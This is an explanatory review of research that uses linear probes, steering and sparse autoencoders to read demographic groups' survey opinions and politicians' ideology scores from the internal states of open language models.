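# Probing language models for knowledge of how different groups would answer

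## What is being read, and from where

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Researchers have tried to use such programs to predict how a social group, say Republicans or people without a high-school diploma, would answer a question in an opinion poll. They can tell the model whom to answer as and take the answer it gives. Or they can record the numbers inside the model while it processes the question, and train a small separate program, called a linear probe, to predict the group's answers from those numbers. The probe's predictions are often closer to the real poll results. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang) reports an improvement of 52 to 66%. The model may therefore contain more knowledge about groups than its answers show, but reaching that conclusion takes several steps.

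Interest in probes grew out of disappointment with the first method, because many models give nearly the same answer whichever group the prompt names. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested the base version of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. They compared its answers under each education label with the real answers of each education group. Among real people, disagreement grows with the gap in schooling, but the model's answers did not show this pattern. In the preprint *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) replaced the whole identity in the prompt and found that the predictions of Mistral-7B, another open model, moved by less than 2% of their error. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared prompts that differed only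 in their demographic clauses and found no consistent overall gain from including them.

Some models fail in the other direction. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four chat models, two Claude and two Llama, and found that they exaggerate group differences. Politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Part of that figure may arise because the models' answers vary too little within each group, which inflates the share the group label explains. But the gaps between groups were also two to four times too wide, so a lack of variety can't fully explain the figure. Answers that change with the label therefore don't prove knowledge either. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that picking the more responsive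 version of a model could worsen the fit to human answers. Recalibrating the probabilities removed most of that loss of fit, but not the errors in how the groups ranked.

Outputs alone can't show whether a model gives a flat answer because it has no information about how the groups differ or because the last steps of the computation lose that information. The format of the question also affects the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put census questions to 43 models and found that the order and lettering of the options accounted for much of the difference between the models' answers. Once the order was random, the models gave similar, fairly balanced answers. Asking in another way doesn't always help. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) reports that when a prompt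 names two traits, the answers reflect only one of them, whether the model estimates counts for a crowd or plays one respondent at a time.

After Suh and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B on survey results, the education pattern appeared, even for four education levels absent from the training data. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had. But the data included people without a high-school diploma and college graduates, who are near the two ends of the scale, so the model may have learned the pattern from those groups and inferred the rest.

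### The human answers

Most of this research relies on the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 randomly selected US adults whom the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, surveys repeatedly. According to Pew's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?*, the invitations have gone to a random sample of postal addresses since 2018.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 15 of these polls into OpinionQA, a dataset for language models with 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the group answer distribution is the share of the group that picks each option, weighted to correct for sampling bias. The paper tests identity prompts on a smaller set of 500 especially contentious questions and 22 groups, and "OpinionQA" in later papers often refers to this set.

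Suh and colleagues built a larger collection, SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 group-question pairs. Panel surveys outside OpinionQA supplied 3,229 of the questions. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, so they can be used to test whether a method works beyond one pollster's style. The 22 groups cover region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology and religion. Their sizes vary widely, and in one survey Southerners made up 38% of respondents and Muslims 0.7%. For the smallest groups, the "true" distribution is a rough estimate, so no prediction can be expected to match it exactly.

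In the spring of 2017, for example, Pew Research Center (2017) surveyed 3,930 adults about guns and asked how much the ease of getting them legally contributes to gun violence, on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". Among Democrats, 43% chose "a great deal", compared with 15% of Republicans (Axios, *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control*, 2017). On a companion question about guns obtained illegally, Pew reports that 53% of all adults chose "a great deal" and that gun owners and non-owners held similar views. They agreed much less about legal access. A model needs some knowledge of gun owners to do well on the question about legal access, but not on the one about illegal access.

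Santurkar and colleagues begin with an identity prompt, which tells the model which group the respondent belongs to. The prompt takes one of three forms: the answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. The survey question and its lettered options follow. The researchers then take the answer-letter probabilities (the model's next-token probabilities for A, B, C and so on), leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to one. For each question, they kept whichever of the three prompts worked best. Even with this favorable selection, the gains over using no identity prompt were modest.

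### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 entries each.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, units that work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a prompt contains "Democrat" and ends with "Answer:", a head can carry information about the party to the final token, where the model needs it. The second part is a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

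$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream.

After the last layer, $L$, one step remains, the unembedding. The model has a vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, multiplies it with the final hidden state, and converts the scores into probabilities (a rescaling step just before this is left out here):

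$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v \cdot h_L)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w \cdot h_L)}$$

The answer-letter probabilities are the entries of $P$ for the option letters.

A probe can read from many places in a model. Robbani counts 33 points along the residual stream of Mistral-7B, one before the first layer and one after each layer, and 1,024 attention heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. The residual stream at any point contains the sum of the layers' outputs so far. A single head's output contains far less, but a faint signal may be easier to find there than in the sum. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed the heads of three open models for political perspective. Survey studies usually read at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed both the identity and the question.

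These methods require access to the model's internals, so the experiments use open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the much larger commercial systems.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose the aim is to predict answers to questions with three options. The researcher writes one prompt for every pair of group $g$ and question $q$, runs each prompt through the model, and saves the hidden state $x_{gq}$ at one chosen layer and token. The model stays frozen: its own weights don't change at any point. Next to each saved vector the researcher places the distribution that the survey found, $p_{gq}$. The probe is a formula that turns the vector into a predicted distribution:

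$$\hat p_{gq}(k) = \frac{\exp(\theta_k \cdot x_{gq} + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\theta_j \cdot x_{gq} + b_j)}$$

$K$ is the number of options. For each option $k$, the probe has a list of weights $\theta_k$, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, and a constant $b_k$. Training adjusts these until the predictions are close to the survey results. With three options and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 12,300 weights, far fewer than a model with seven billion. If the target is a single number, such as a politician's place on a left-right scale, the probe can be a linear regression, $\hat y = w \cdot x + b$.

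The researcher then tests the probe on data that was not used to train it. If the training set includes Democrats' answers to the gun question and the test set includes Republicans' answers to it, the probe can score well by recognizing the question. Keeping whole questions out of training prevents this. The researcher can repeat the procedure at every layer to see where predictions improve, but has to choose the best layer using data separate from the final test set, or chance will inflate the score.

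The probe has nearly the same form as the unembedding. Both multiply a hidden state by fixed weights and turn the scores into probabilities. The unembedding's weights were learned by predicting text of every kind, while the probe's are learned from survey results. So when a probe on the last hidden state predicts the survey better than the model's own probabilities for the answer letters, both predictions come from the same hidden state, but only the probe was fitted to survey results.

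### Measuring the error

KL divergence is one of two error measures that recur in these experiments. It measures how badly a prediction $\hat p$ underrates the answers that the group gives, $p$. It is zero for a perfect match and grows without limit as the predicted probability of an answer that people do choose approaches zero.

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, \hat p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\,\log\frac{p(k)}{\hat p(k)}$$

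Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. $F$ is the sum of the shares from the first option through option $k$.

$$W(p,\hat p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lvert F_p(k) - F_{\hat p}(k) \rvert$$

Only the Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", predicting "a fair amount" is a smaller mistake than predicting "not at all", but KL divergence treats both mistakes alike.

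On the gun question, merging every answer other than "a great deal" into one puts Democrats at 43 to 57 and Republicans at 15 to 85. Predicting the Republican distribution for Democrats gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.28 and a KL divergence of about 0.23. Predicting the midpoint, 29%, for everybody halves the Wasserstein distance for Democrats, to 0.14, but cuts the KL divergence by four fifths, to about 0.04, even though the prediction contains no information about party. A large percentage improvement in KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a group-blind guess would have scored.

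Suh and colleagues give two reference points for the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA. Spreading the probability evenly over the options gives an average distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same human respondents gives 0.031, which is about as low as a prediction could get. Llama-2-7B with an identity prompt scored 0.173, hardly better than the even spread, and 0.106 after training on SubPOP.

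### Five claims that are easy to run together

The claim that "the model knows how Democrats would answer" can mean five different things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others.

1. A probe can decode the answer. On new questions its predictions come close to the survey. This is the one claim that a probing experiment tests directly. A failure proves less than a success, because the hidden state may hold the information in a form that no linear formula can read.

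2. The model supplies the answer, and the probe does not. A probe trains on thousands of real survey results. It may learn from them that first options tend to be popular, or that questions about guns tend to split a certain way, and need the hidden state only to recognize the wording. One check is selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels that it could only memorize.

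3. The information concerns the group and not only the question. The comparison here is with a group-blind baseline, a prediction that uses the question but ignores who is answering. A probe that gives 29% for both parties on the gun question has learned something about guns and nothing about Democrats.

4. The model uses the information when it answers. A hidden state can contain things that have no effect on the output, and a probe will find them all the same. To test for use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by activation patching: they replace part of the hidden state from one prompt with that from another and see whether the answer changes.

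5. The model can voice the information. This depends on how one asks. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early model trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, as Santurkar and colleagues found. Letters from such a model reveal little about the spread of opinion in a group, yet the same model might write a sensible figure if asked what percentage of Democrats would choose "a great deal".

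The third claim matters most when a chat model fails to take on a group's view. If it is false, the model contains no information about the group, so better prompts won't help. If the second and third claims hold but the fourth or fifth fails, the model contains the information, and the fault lies somewhere between the hidden state and the answer.

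## Reading legislators' ideology scores from attention heads

A politician's place on the left-right scale is an easier target for a probe than a group's survey answers, because political scientists have already computed a score for every member of the US Congress. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) trained probes to predict these scores from the output of single attention heads. To their knowledge, nobody had looked for linear representations of political perspective in language models before.

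### A score computed from votes

The ideology scores are DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from -1 for the most liberal politicians to 1 for the most conservative. The method uses only roll-call votes, in which each member's vote is recorded, and ignores what the bills say and what members say about them. It treats each vote as a choice between two points on a scale, one for passing the bill and one for rejecting it, and assumes that members usually vote for the point nearer to their own position. It then searches for the positions that best reproduce the voting record, so the more often two members vote the same way, the closer their scores tend to be.

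"DW" stands for "dynamic weighted". As Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a member's position can change over time, but only in a straight line, which makes scores from different Congresses comparable. The probing studies leave out a second dimension, which covers regional and racial divisions. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the first dimension alone explains 83% of the variation in members' votes.

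The score correlates strongly with party, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. Critics also object that the votes of a political elite may not reflect differences between issues or the public's more varied beliefs.

### From names to scores

Kim and colleagues used the 552 politicians of the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including the president. For each, they wrote a prompt that asks for a statement by the named person, "a politician in the United States", and starts the answer with "In 2019", the name, and "said that". The prompt doesn't mention party or state. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any text. The three models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B, each have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, so each model produces 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers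 per politician.

For each head they fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i}\left(y_i - \theta \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the DW-NOMINATE score of politician $i$, $x_i$ is the head's output for that politician, and $\theta$ holds the 128 weights. The penalty matters because a probe with 128 weights can easily overfit when it is trained on only 276 politicians. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 instead of 0 raised the best result for Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.818 to 0.854.

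These figures are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the predicted scores with the order of the real ones. A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers split the politicians at random into two halves, trained on one half and predicted the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two correlations.

| Model | Best head | Layer of best head | Average of 32 best heads | News outlets | Steering |
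|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.861 | 24 | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

Many heads between about layer 10 and layer 20 reached roughly 0.8. The information is spread across many heads, since averaging the predictions of the best 512 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, half of the total, still gave 0.848. Small neural networks used as probes did about as well as linear probes, with best results of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872.

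Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna are both chat versions of Llama-2, and four heads appear in the top ten of both. The signal was probably there before their chat training, since two separate rounds of training would be unlikely to put it in the same heads.

The researchers also applied the same probes, without retraining them, to 400 news outlets. Each prompt named an outlet and began a report by it. They compared the probes' predictions with the outlets' ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels of analysts rate individual articles. The correlations ranged from 0.720 to 0.798. For 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation for the Llama-2 probes was 0.531 overall. It was much higher in New Zealand (0.920) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but weak or negative in some other countries.

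### Pushing the model left and right

To test whether these directions affect what a model writes, Kim and colleagues added them to the outputs of the most predictive heads at every token the model generated:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

$\sigma$ measures how much the head's output usually varies, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, from -30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each essay's political slant. Ten human annotators, chosen for political balance, also rated 21 of the essays, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their average.

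The last column of the table gives the correlation between the strength of the push and the slant of the essay when the researchers steered at least 64 heads. The effect was clear, but it was much stronger in Llama-2-7B-chat than in the other two models. When the push was stronger than 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, steering heads below layer 22 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads from layer 22 onward had practically no effect. Yet a head in layer 26 is among that model's ten best for predicting DW-NOMINATE. A probe can therefore succeed on a head even when steering the heads in that part of the network barely changes the slant of the text. Where steering does work, it shows that the output responds to an artificial change, but not that the model relies on this direction when nobody intervenes.

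### How much of the correlation is party?

Party alone can produce a rank correlation of 0.85, so a probe that reaches it may not be able to tell a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one. Suppose that the two parties are equally large and don't overlap on the scale. A guess that gives every Democrat one number and every Republican a higher one then has a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87, which is as good as the best heads.

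The probes, however, give each politician a different number, and this changes the comparison. If their predictions separated the parties perfectly but put the members of each in random order, the correlation would be only 0.75. Some correct ordering within the parties raises it:

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

where $r$ is the rank correlation within each party. A result of 0.854 would require an $r$ of about 0.4, and Vicuna's 0.885 about 0.54. So the published figures suggest that the probes do pick up some differences within parties. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that no prediction falls on the wrong side of the party line.

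Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within each party. A correlation near zero among Democrats alone would mean that the heads contain little more than a party label. A high correlation would mean that they contain a finer scale of ideology, or at least cues that correlate with it. For example, a first name often indicates a politician's sex, and men and women in the same party may vote differently on average.

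### Recalling a name or recognizing a view

The prompts contain almost no political information besides the name, so whatever the probe reads about the politician's views must come from the model's training. Kim and colleagues say the models may have memorized the public DW-NOMINATE scores. The result for news outlets counts against this, because outlets have no such scores. But the models could still have memorized reputations, since the web is full of remarks about where both Fox News and Elizabeth Warren stand.

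Nourji, a student at Brown University, repeated the experiment and got the same correlation, 0.854, for Llama-2-7B-chat. He then asked the models to spell the same names backwards, a task unrelated to politics. The best heads still reached 0.771 in Llama-2, 0.682 in Llama-3.1-8B (compared with 0.881 for the political prompt) and 0.692 in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B (compared with 0.833). The name alone therefore accounts for a large part of the result, and the correlations it produces are close to the 0.75 that a party label alone could explain. The political prompt raises the correlations further, perhaps by making the models draw on more of their information about the person.

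A better test would use politicians the model has never encountered. Researchers could invent a name, describe the person's positions without mentioning a party, and check whether the probe places the person correctly. A probe that only picks up reputations would fail. Kim and colleagues don't include such a test. The closest they come is applying the probe to each token as the model writes essays about policy issues, using prompts that name nobody. The probe scored passages defending a woman's right to decide about her own body as liberal, and passages about the problems immigration can cause as conservative. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

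They also steered Llama-2-7B-chat while it wrote about two events from after its training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a strike by car workers. With 21 essays per event, the correlation between steering strength and the essays' slant was 0.479 for the law and 0.470 for the strike. The model can't have memorized opinions on these events, so steering must do more than make it repeat known statements. But the prompts described the events in detail, and familiar arguments about unions or energy would have been enough to slant an essay.

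Probes were less accurate for less famous politicians. Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using similarly computed scores based on their votes. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen. The age of the data can't be the main reason, since results for US Congresses from the same years ranged from 0.798 to 0.874. English-language training text probably mentions these members less often, which would fit the idea that the probes depend on familiar names. Europe's many national parties could also make the task harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fame.

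Picking the best of about a thousand heads, by contrast, is a minor problem. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, a simple form of control task, the correlation was around 0.15. A typical head should average zero on shuffled scores, so 0.15 is roughly what the best head achieves by chance. A formal correction for this selection would barely reduce a correlation of 0.85, especially when so many other heads come close to it.

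### One partisan direction, or several concepts?

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, objects to using vote scores as a target because they contain no information about how partisans talk, and talk is what a language model produces. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed each tweet separately, and a probe at each layer of the residual stream predicted the author's party. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4% of the tweets.

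Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show, but the two figures use different measures, which makes the gap look wider than it is. At layer 18, the scores of the two parties' tweets lie 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between them would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. That is still well above the 64.4% from the direct question, but the probe was trained on many labeled tweets, while the direct question included no examples. Tam also doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probe may rely on some politicians' writing habits as well as their party's language.

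She then added or subtracted this direction at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts. For the opening "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the completion cited an Economic Policy Institute study about benefits for workers when the model was pushed left, and a Cato Institute study about costs to families when it was pushed right. Other completions attributed invented quotations to real politicians. Answers to questions about which car to buy or how to power a home were much the same either way. Tam gives examples but doesn't count how many of the 150 completions changed political slant, so her evidence is harder to assess than the correlations that Kim and colleagues report.

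Some of Tam's examples don't fit a simple switch between left and right. A push to the right still produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. Removing the direction should have made the text neutral, but the model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests, among other explanations, that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. She also broke the hidden states down into narrower features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a sum of a few learned components. The features with the largest weights included one for attacks on the tax authority and immigration policy and another for voting rights, so the single direction seems to combine several topics.

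In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of bundling confuses distinct concepts. Their example is France's National Front, which is called far-right but supports left-leaning economic policies. They replaced the single axis with four: equality versus markets in economics, global versus national interests in foreign affairs, liberty versus authority in civil matters, and progress versus tradition in society. GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements on each axis, based on 970 news headlines. For each of eight open models, linear probes at the best layers identified whether new statements leaned left or right with an average accuracy of 92 to 96%.

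In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to -0.17. A probe for a single left-right axis could therefore confuse the two concepts if it read from an early layer. But the method that found these directions doesn't use the left and right labels to fit them, and it classified statements in this model much less accurately than the linear probes did (84% against 96%), so the overlap may partly reflect how poorly it found the directions.

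The single-axis probe also did reasonably well on new statements from the same dataset. It fell behind only on statements based on outside material, including an online political quiz, where the four specialized probes stayed accurate. This supports using separate axes, though Hu and colleagues took their definitions of the four axes from that quiz, which gave the specialized probes an advantage.

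In their steering experiment, they also asked Llama-3-8B about taxing the rich to help the poor and steered it toward the political right. "Negative" became a leading candidate for the next token in the later layers, but in the last two layers it was replaced by "subject", which can begin a reply that the question is subjective. A probe on an earlier layer could therefore detect a leaning that doesn't appear in the answer.

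### From a score to an answer

In an earlier paper, also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions learned from DW-NOMINATE. The steering transferred well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating voters' preferences. So a direction that captures how liberal or conservative something sounds doesn't necessarily control the choices a model makes for a voter.

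A survey answer depends on the question as well as on the person. A gun owner's ideology score is the same for both of Pew's questions about gun violence, although owners and non-owners differed much more on one than on the other. To predict the answers, a researcher would also need to know how strongly each question divides people along the left-right scale.

An average score also doesn't determine how opinion is spread within a group. A group of moderates can have the same average as a group split evenly between the far left and the far right, yet the moderates might all choose the middle option on a question while the split group chooses the two ends. Many groups in opinion surveys, such as Southerners, Muslims or people without a high-school diploma, also differ from the rest of the population in ways that have little to do with how Congress votes. To predict how a group's answers are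 distributed, a probe has to learn from the answers of such groups and read hidden states that contain both the group and the question.

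## Reading the survey answers of 22 demographic groups

Jahanparast and colleagues used probes to predict the survey answers themselves. For each of 22 demographic groups, such as Southerners, atheists and people with incomes below $30,000, a probe predicts what share of the group picks each option of a question. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as the first study to probe language models' internal knowledge of opinions. Besides the 52 to 66% improvement over the models' own outputs, they report that the probes were almost as accurate as fine-tuning, which means training the model itself further on survey results, and used nearly 300 times less computation.

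### How the probes work

Jahanparast and colleagues used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Each prompt gives the respondent's group and then a survey question. They tried the three kinds of identity prompt that Santurkar and colleagues had used. One set pairs all 22 groups with 321 questions, which makes 7,062 prompts.

Each prompt produces two predictions, one from the answer-letter probabilities and one from a linear probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and number of options. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for a final test on questions the probe had not seen.

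The probe's weights depend on an option's position, not its content. One list of weights has to predict the popularity of the first option on every question, whether that option is "favor", "a great deal" or "worse off". The probe therefore needs a hidden state that already contains something like "this group would mostly pick A", which means that the model has matched the opinion to the letter. It can't work by finding, say, a direction for supporting gun control. This design also lets a probe gain accuracy by learning how popular first options usually are, if the prompts keep the survey's order of options, as those of Santurkar and colleagues do.

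The table shows how much lower the probe's KL divergence from the human answers was than that of the answer-letter probabilities.

| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 71% |

The published range of 52 to 66% matches the two results for Llama-3.1-8B. Jahanparast and colleagues found an average reduction of about 60% across models, probe types and prompt formats.

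These percentages depend on how bad the model's own answers were as well as how good the probe was, so a large improvement can still leave a poor prediction. Suppose a model puts 90% on "a great deal" when it answers the gun question as a Democrat. The share among real Democrats was 43%, so the KL divergence is about 0.67. Cutting that by 66% leaves about 0.23, which is the error from using the Republican figures for Democrats.

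Vicuna's results may look best for the same reason. As a chat model, Vicuna may put nearly all its probability on one option. KL divergence penalizes that heavily, so even a modest probe would reduce it a lot. The percentages alone don't show that Vicuna's hidden states contain more about public opinion than Mistral's.

### Where the information appears

The researchers repeated the probing at every layer. The predictions improved quickly in the first half of each model, especially between about layers 10 and 15. After layer 15 they stayed level, and a probe on the last hidden state did as well as the best probe at any other layer. Kim and colleagues had found their most informative heads for politicians' ideology in a similar region, mostly between layers 10 and 20.

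This curve has at least two possible explanations. The model may work out the group's opinion in the middle layers. Or the probe may only recognize the topic and have learned how people in general answer questions on it. Such a probe would also improve over the layers, because it reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which contains little about the question until attention heads have copied it over from earlier tokens. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to measure at each layer how well the probe predicts the differences between groups, separately from how well it predicts the average answer.

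Jahanparast and colleagues also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express. The KL divergence differed by only 0.005 on average. They conclude that the models encode the answer distributions linearly in the layers where probes do best. This fits what Kim and colleagues found for ideology scores. The result doesn't rule out further information encoded nonlinearly, since a network trained on several hundred questions may have too few examples to find it.

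### How fine-tuning compares

The comparison with fine-tuning used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights in place and learns a small correction to some of them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with few entries, and training changes only those two. The correction affects the hidden states, so LoRA can in principle teach the model things it didn't contain before.

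The probes achieved at least 85% of LoRA's improvement with 278 times fewer trained weights, a ratio that seems to be the source of the "nearly 300 times" figure. For a three-option probe, it implies about 3.4 million trained weights for LoRA. But both methods still have to run a model with seven or eight billion weights on every prompt.

This is a better comparison than the one with the model's own answers, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn from survey results. It suggests that most of what survey training adds is available without changing the hidden states. That fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mainly helps a model express knowledge it already had. Another possible explanation is that both methods learn the same general habits of survey respondents from the training data.

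Suh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on SubPOP. Measured in Wasserstein distance, this closed about 47% of the gap between the model's original answers and a fresh sample of real respondents. This figure can't be compared directly with the probes' results, which are for other models and use KL divergence.

Robbani points out that this kind of fine-tuning works well on the surveys a model was trained on and less well on unseen ones. He suggests that it may teach the model a mapping that suits one survey, without connecting the model's answers to what it already encodes about groups. If so, a probe should generalize to new surveys better than a fine-tuned model does. He leaves that test to future work.

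### Is the unembedding at fault?

Jahanparast and colleagues argue that if the hidden states contain the answers, the model fails to give them because the information gets lost in the unembedding. A probe on the last hidden state does as well as any other, so the later layers haven't destroyed the information, and only the unembedding comes between that hidden state and the output.

They then fine-tuned only the unembedding of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers. The KL divergence of its answers fell by 61.8% for questions with two options and by 46.4% for questions with three. These reductions are about nine tenths of the probe's (66% and 52%) and 75 to 78% of LoRA's.

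This experiment is not really independent confirmation, because the unembedding and the probe have nearly the same formula, which makes it almost the same as training the probe. When researchers freeze the last hidden state and adjust the unembedding's weights for the option letters until the output fits the survey, they are training a linear probe that starts from the model's original weights.

The probe and the retrained unembedding differ slightly. The model rescales the last hidden state before the unembedding, and training may also lower the probabilities of words that aren't option letters. This could explain why the two sets of results differ by a few points. But once the probe had succeeded on the last hidden state, the retrained unembedding was bound to succeed too, whether or not the original unembedding was faulty and whatever the probe had learned.

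A simplified case shows why the blame is hard to assign. Suppose the hidden state consists of only two numbers. The first, $s$, is the log-odds that a member of the group picks option A, that is, the logarithm of the share who pick it divided by the share who don't. On the gun question, with A as "a great deal", $s$ is -0.28 for Democrats and -1.73 for Republicans. The second number, $t$, is a general pull toward the letter A, and equals 2 for both parties. The unembedding computes the log-odds of the letter A as

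$$0.1\,s + t$$

The model then puts 88% on A for Democrats and 86% for Republicans, while the true shares are 43% and 15%. These outputs suggest that the model has no information about the parties, but a probe that reads $s$ and ignores $t$ would recover both true shares exactly.

The problem in this example is a mismatch between the unembedding and the earlier layers, and there is no reason to blame one rather than the other. A researcher could fix the answers by changing the unembedding's weights so that it reads $s$ at full strength and ignores $t$. Changing the earlier layers so that they make $s$ ten times larger and stop producing $t$ would work just as well. LoRA usually changes the layers and leaves the unembedding alone. If the researchers applied it that way here, it improved the answers more than retraining the unembedding did, even though the unembedding stayed the same.

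It is also unclear whether the unembedding should produce survey percentages. It was trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, where a letter after "Answer:" often comes from an exam with one correct answer. It may therefore do badly on opinion polls because it suits exams, not because it lost information by accident.

More specific tests could narrow the problem down. The model may be overconfident, which a researcher can correct by dividing all the letter scores by one number, called a temperature. When Robbani fitted a temperature to Mistral-7B's answers for groups defined by age and party, the average Wasserstein distance fell only from 0.300 to 0.298, so overconfidence explains very little there. The model may also be biased toward certain letters, as with A in the example. To test for this, a researcher could add a separate constant to each letter's score and fit only those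 two or three constants to the survey data. If this improved the answers about as much as a full probe, the hidden state would have contributed almost nothing to the probe's improvement.

A retrained unembedding would be stronger evidence if the retraining used no opinion surveys. Researchers could train it to output how often people choose each option in an unrelated setting, such as consumer tests, and then apply it to Pew's questions. Success would suggest that the model already represented the groups' opinions and lacked only a way to output the share of people choosing each answer. The existing evidence supports only the narrower claim that the information the probe uses is still present in the last hidden state.

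### Features that mark a group

To find which parts of a model supply information about each group, which the probes don't show, Jahanparast and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention heads. Tam had used the same kind of network to break hidden states down into narrower features. Because only a few features are active at a time, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognize.

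For each layer, the researchers joined the outputs of all the heads into one vector $a$ and computed the features as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big)$$

$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. In this study, TopK keeps the 100 largest of 2,048 entries, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. A second matrix turns $z$ back into an approximation of $a$. Training minimizes the difference between $a$ and this approximation, and uses neither group labels nor survey answers.

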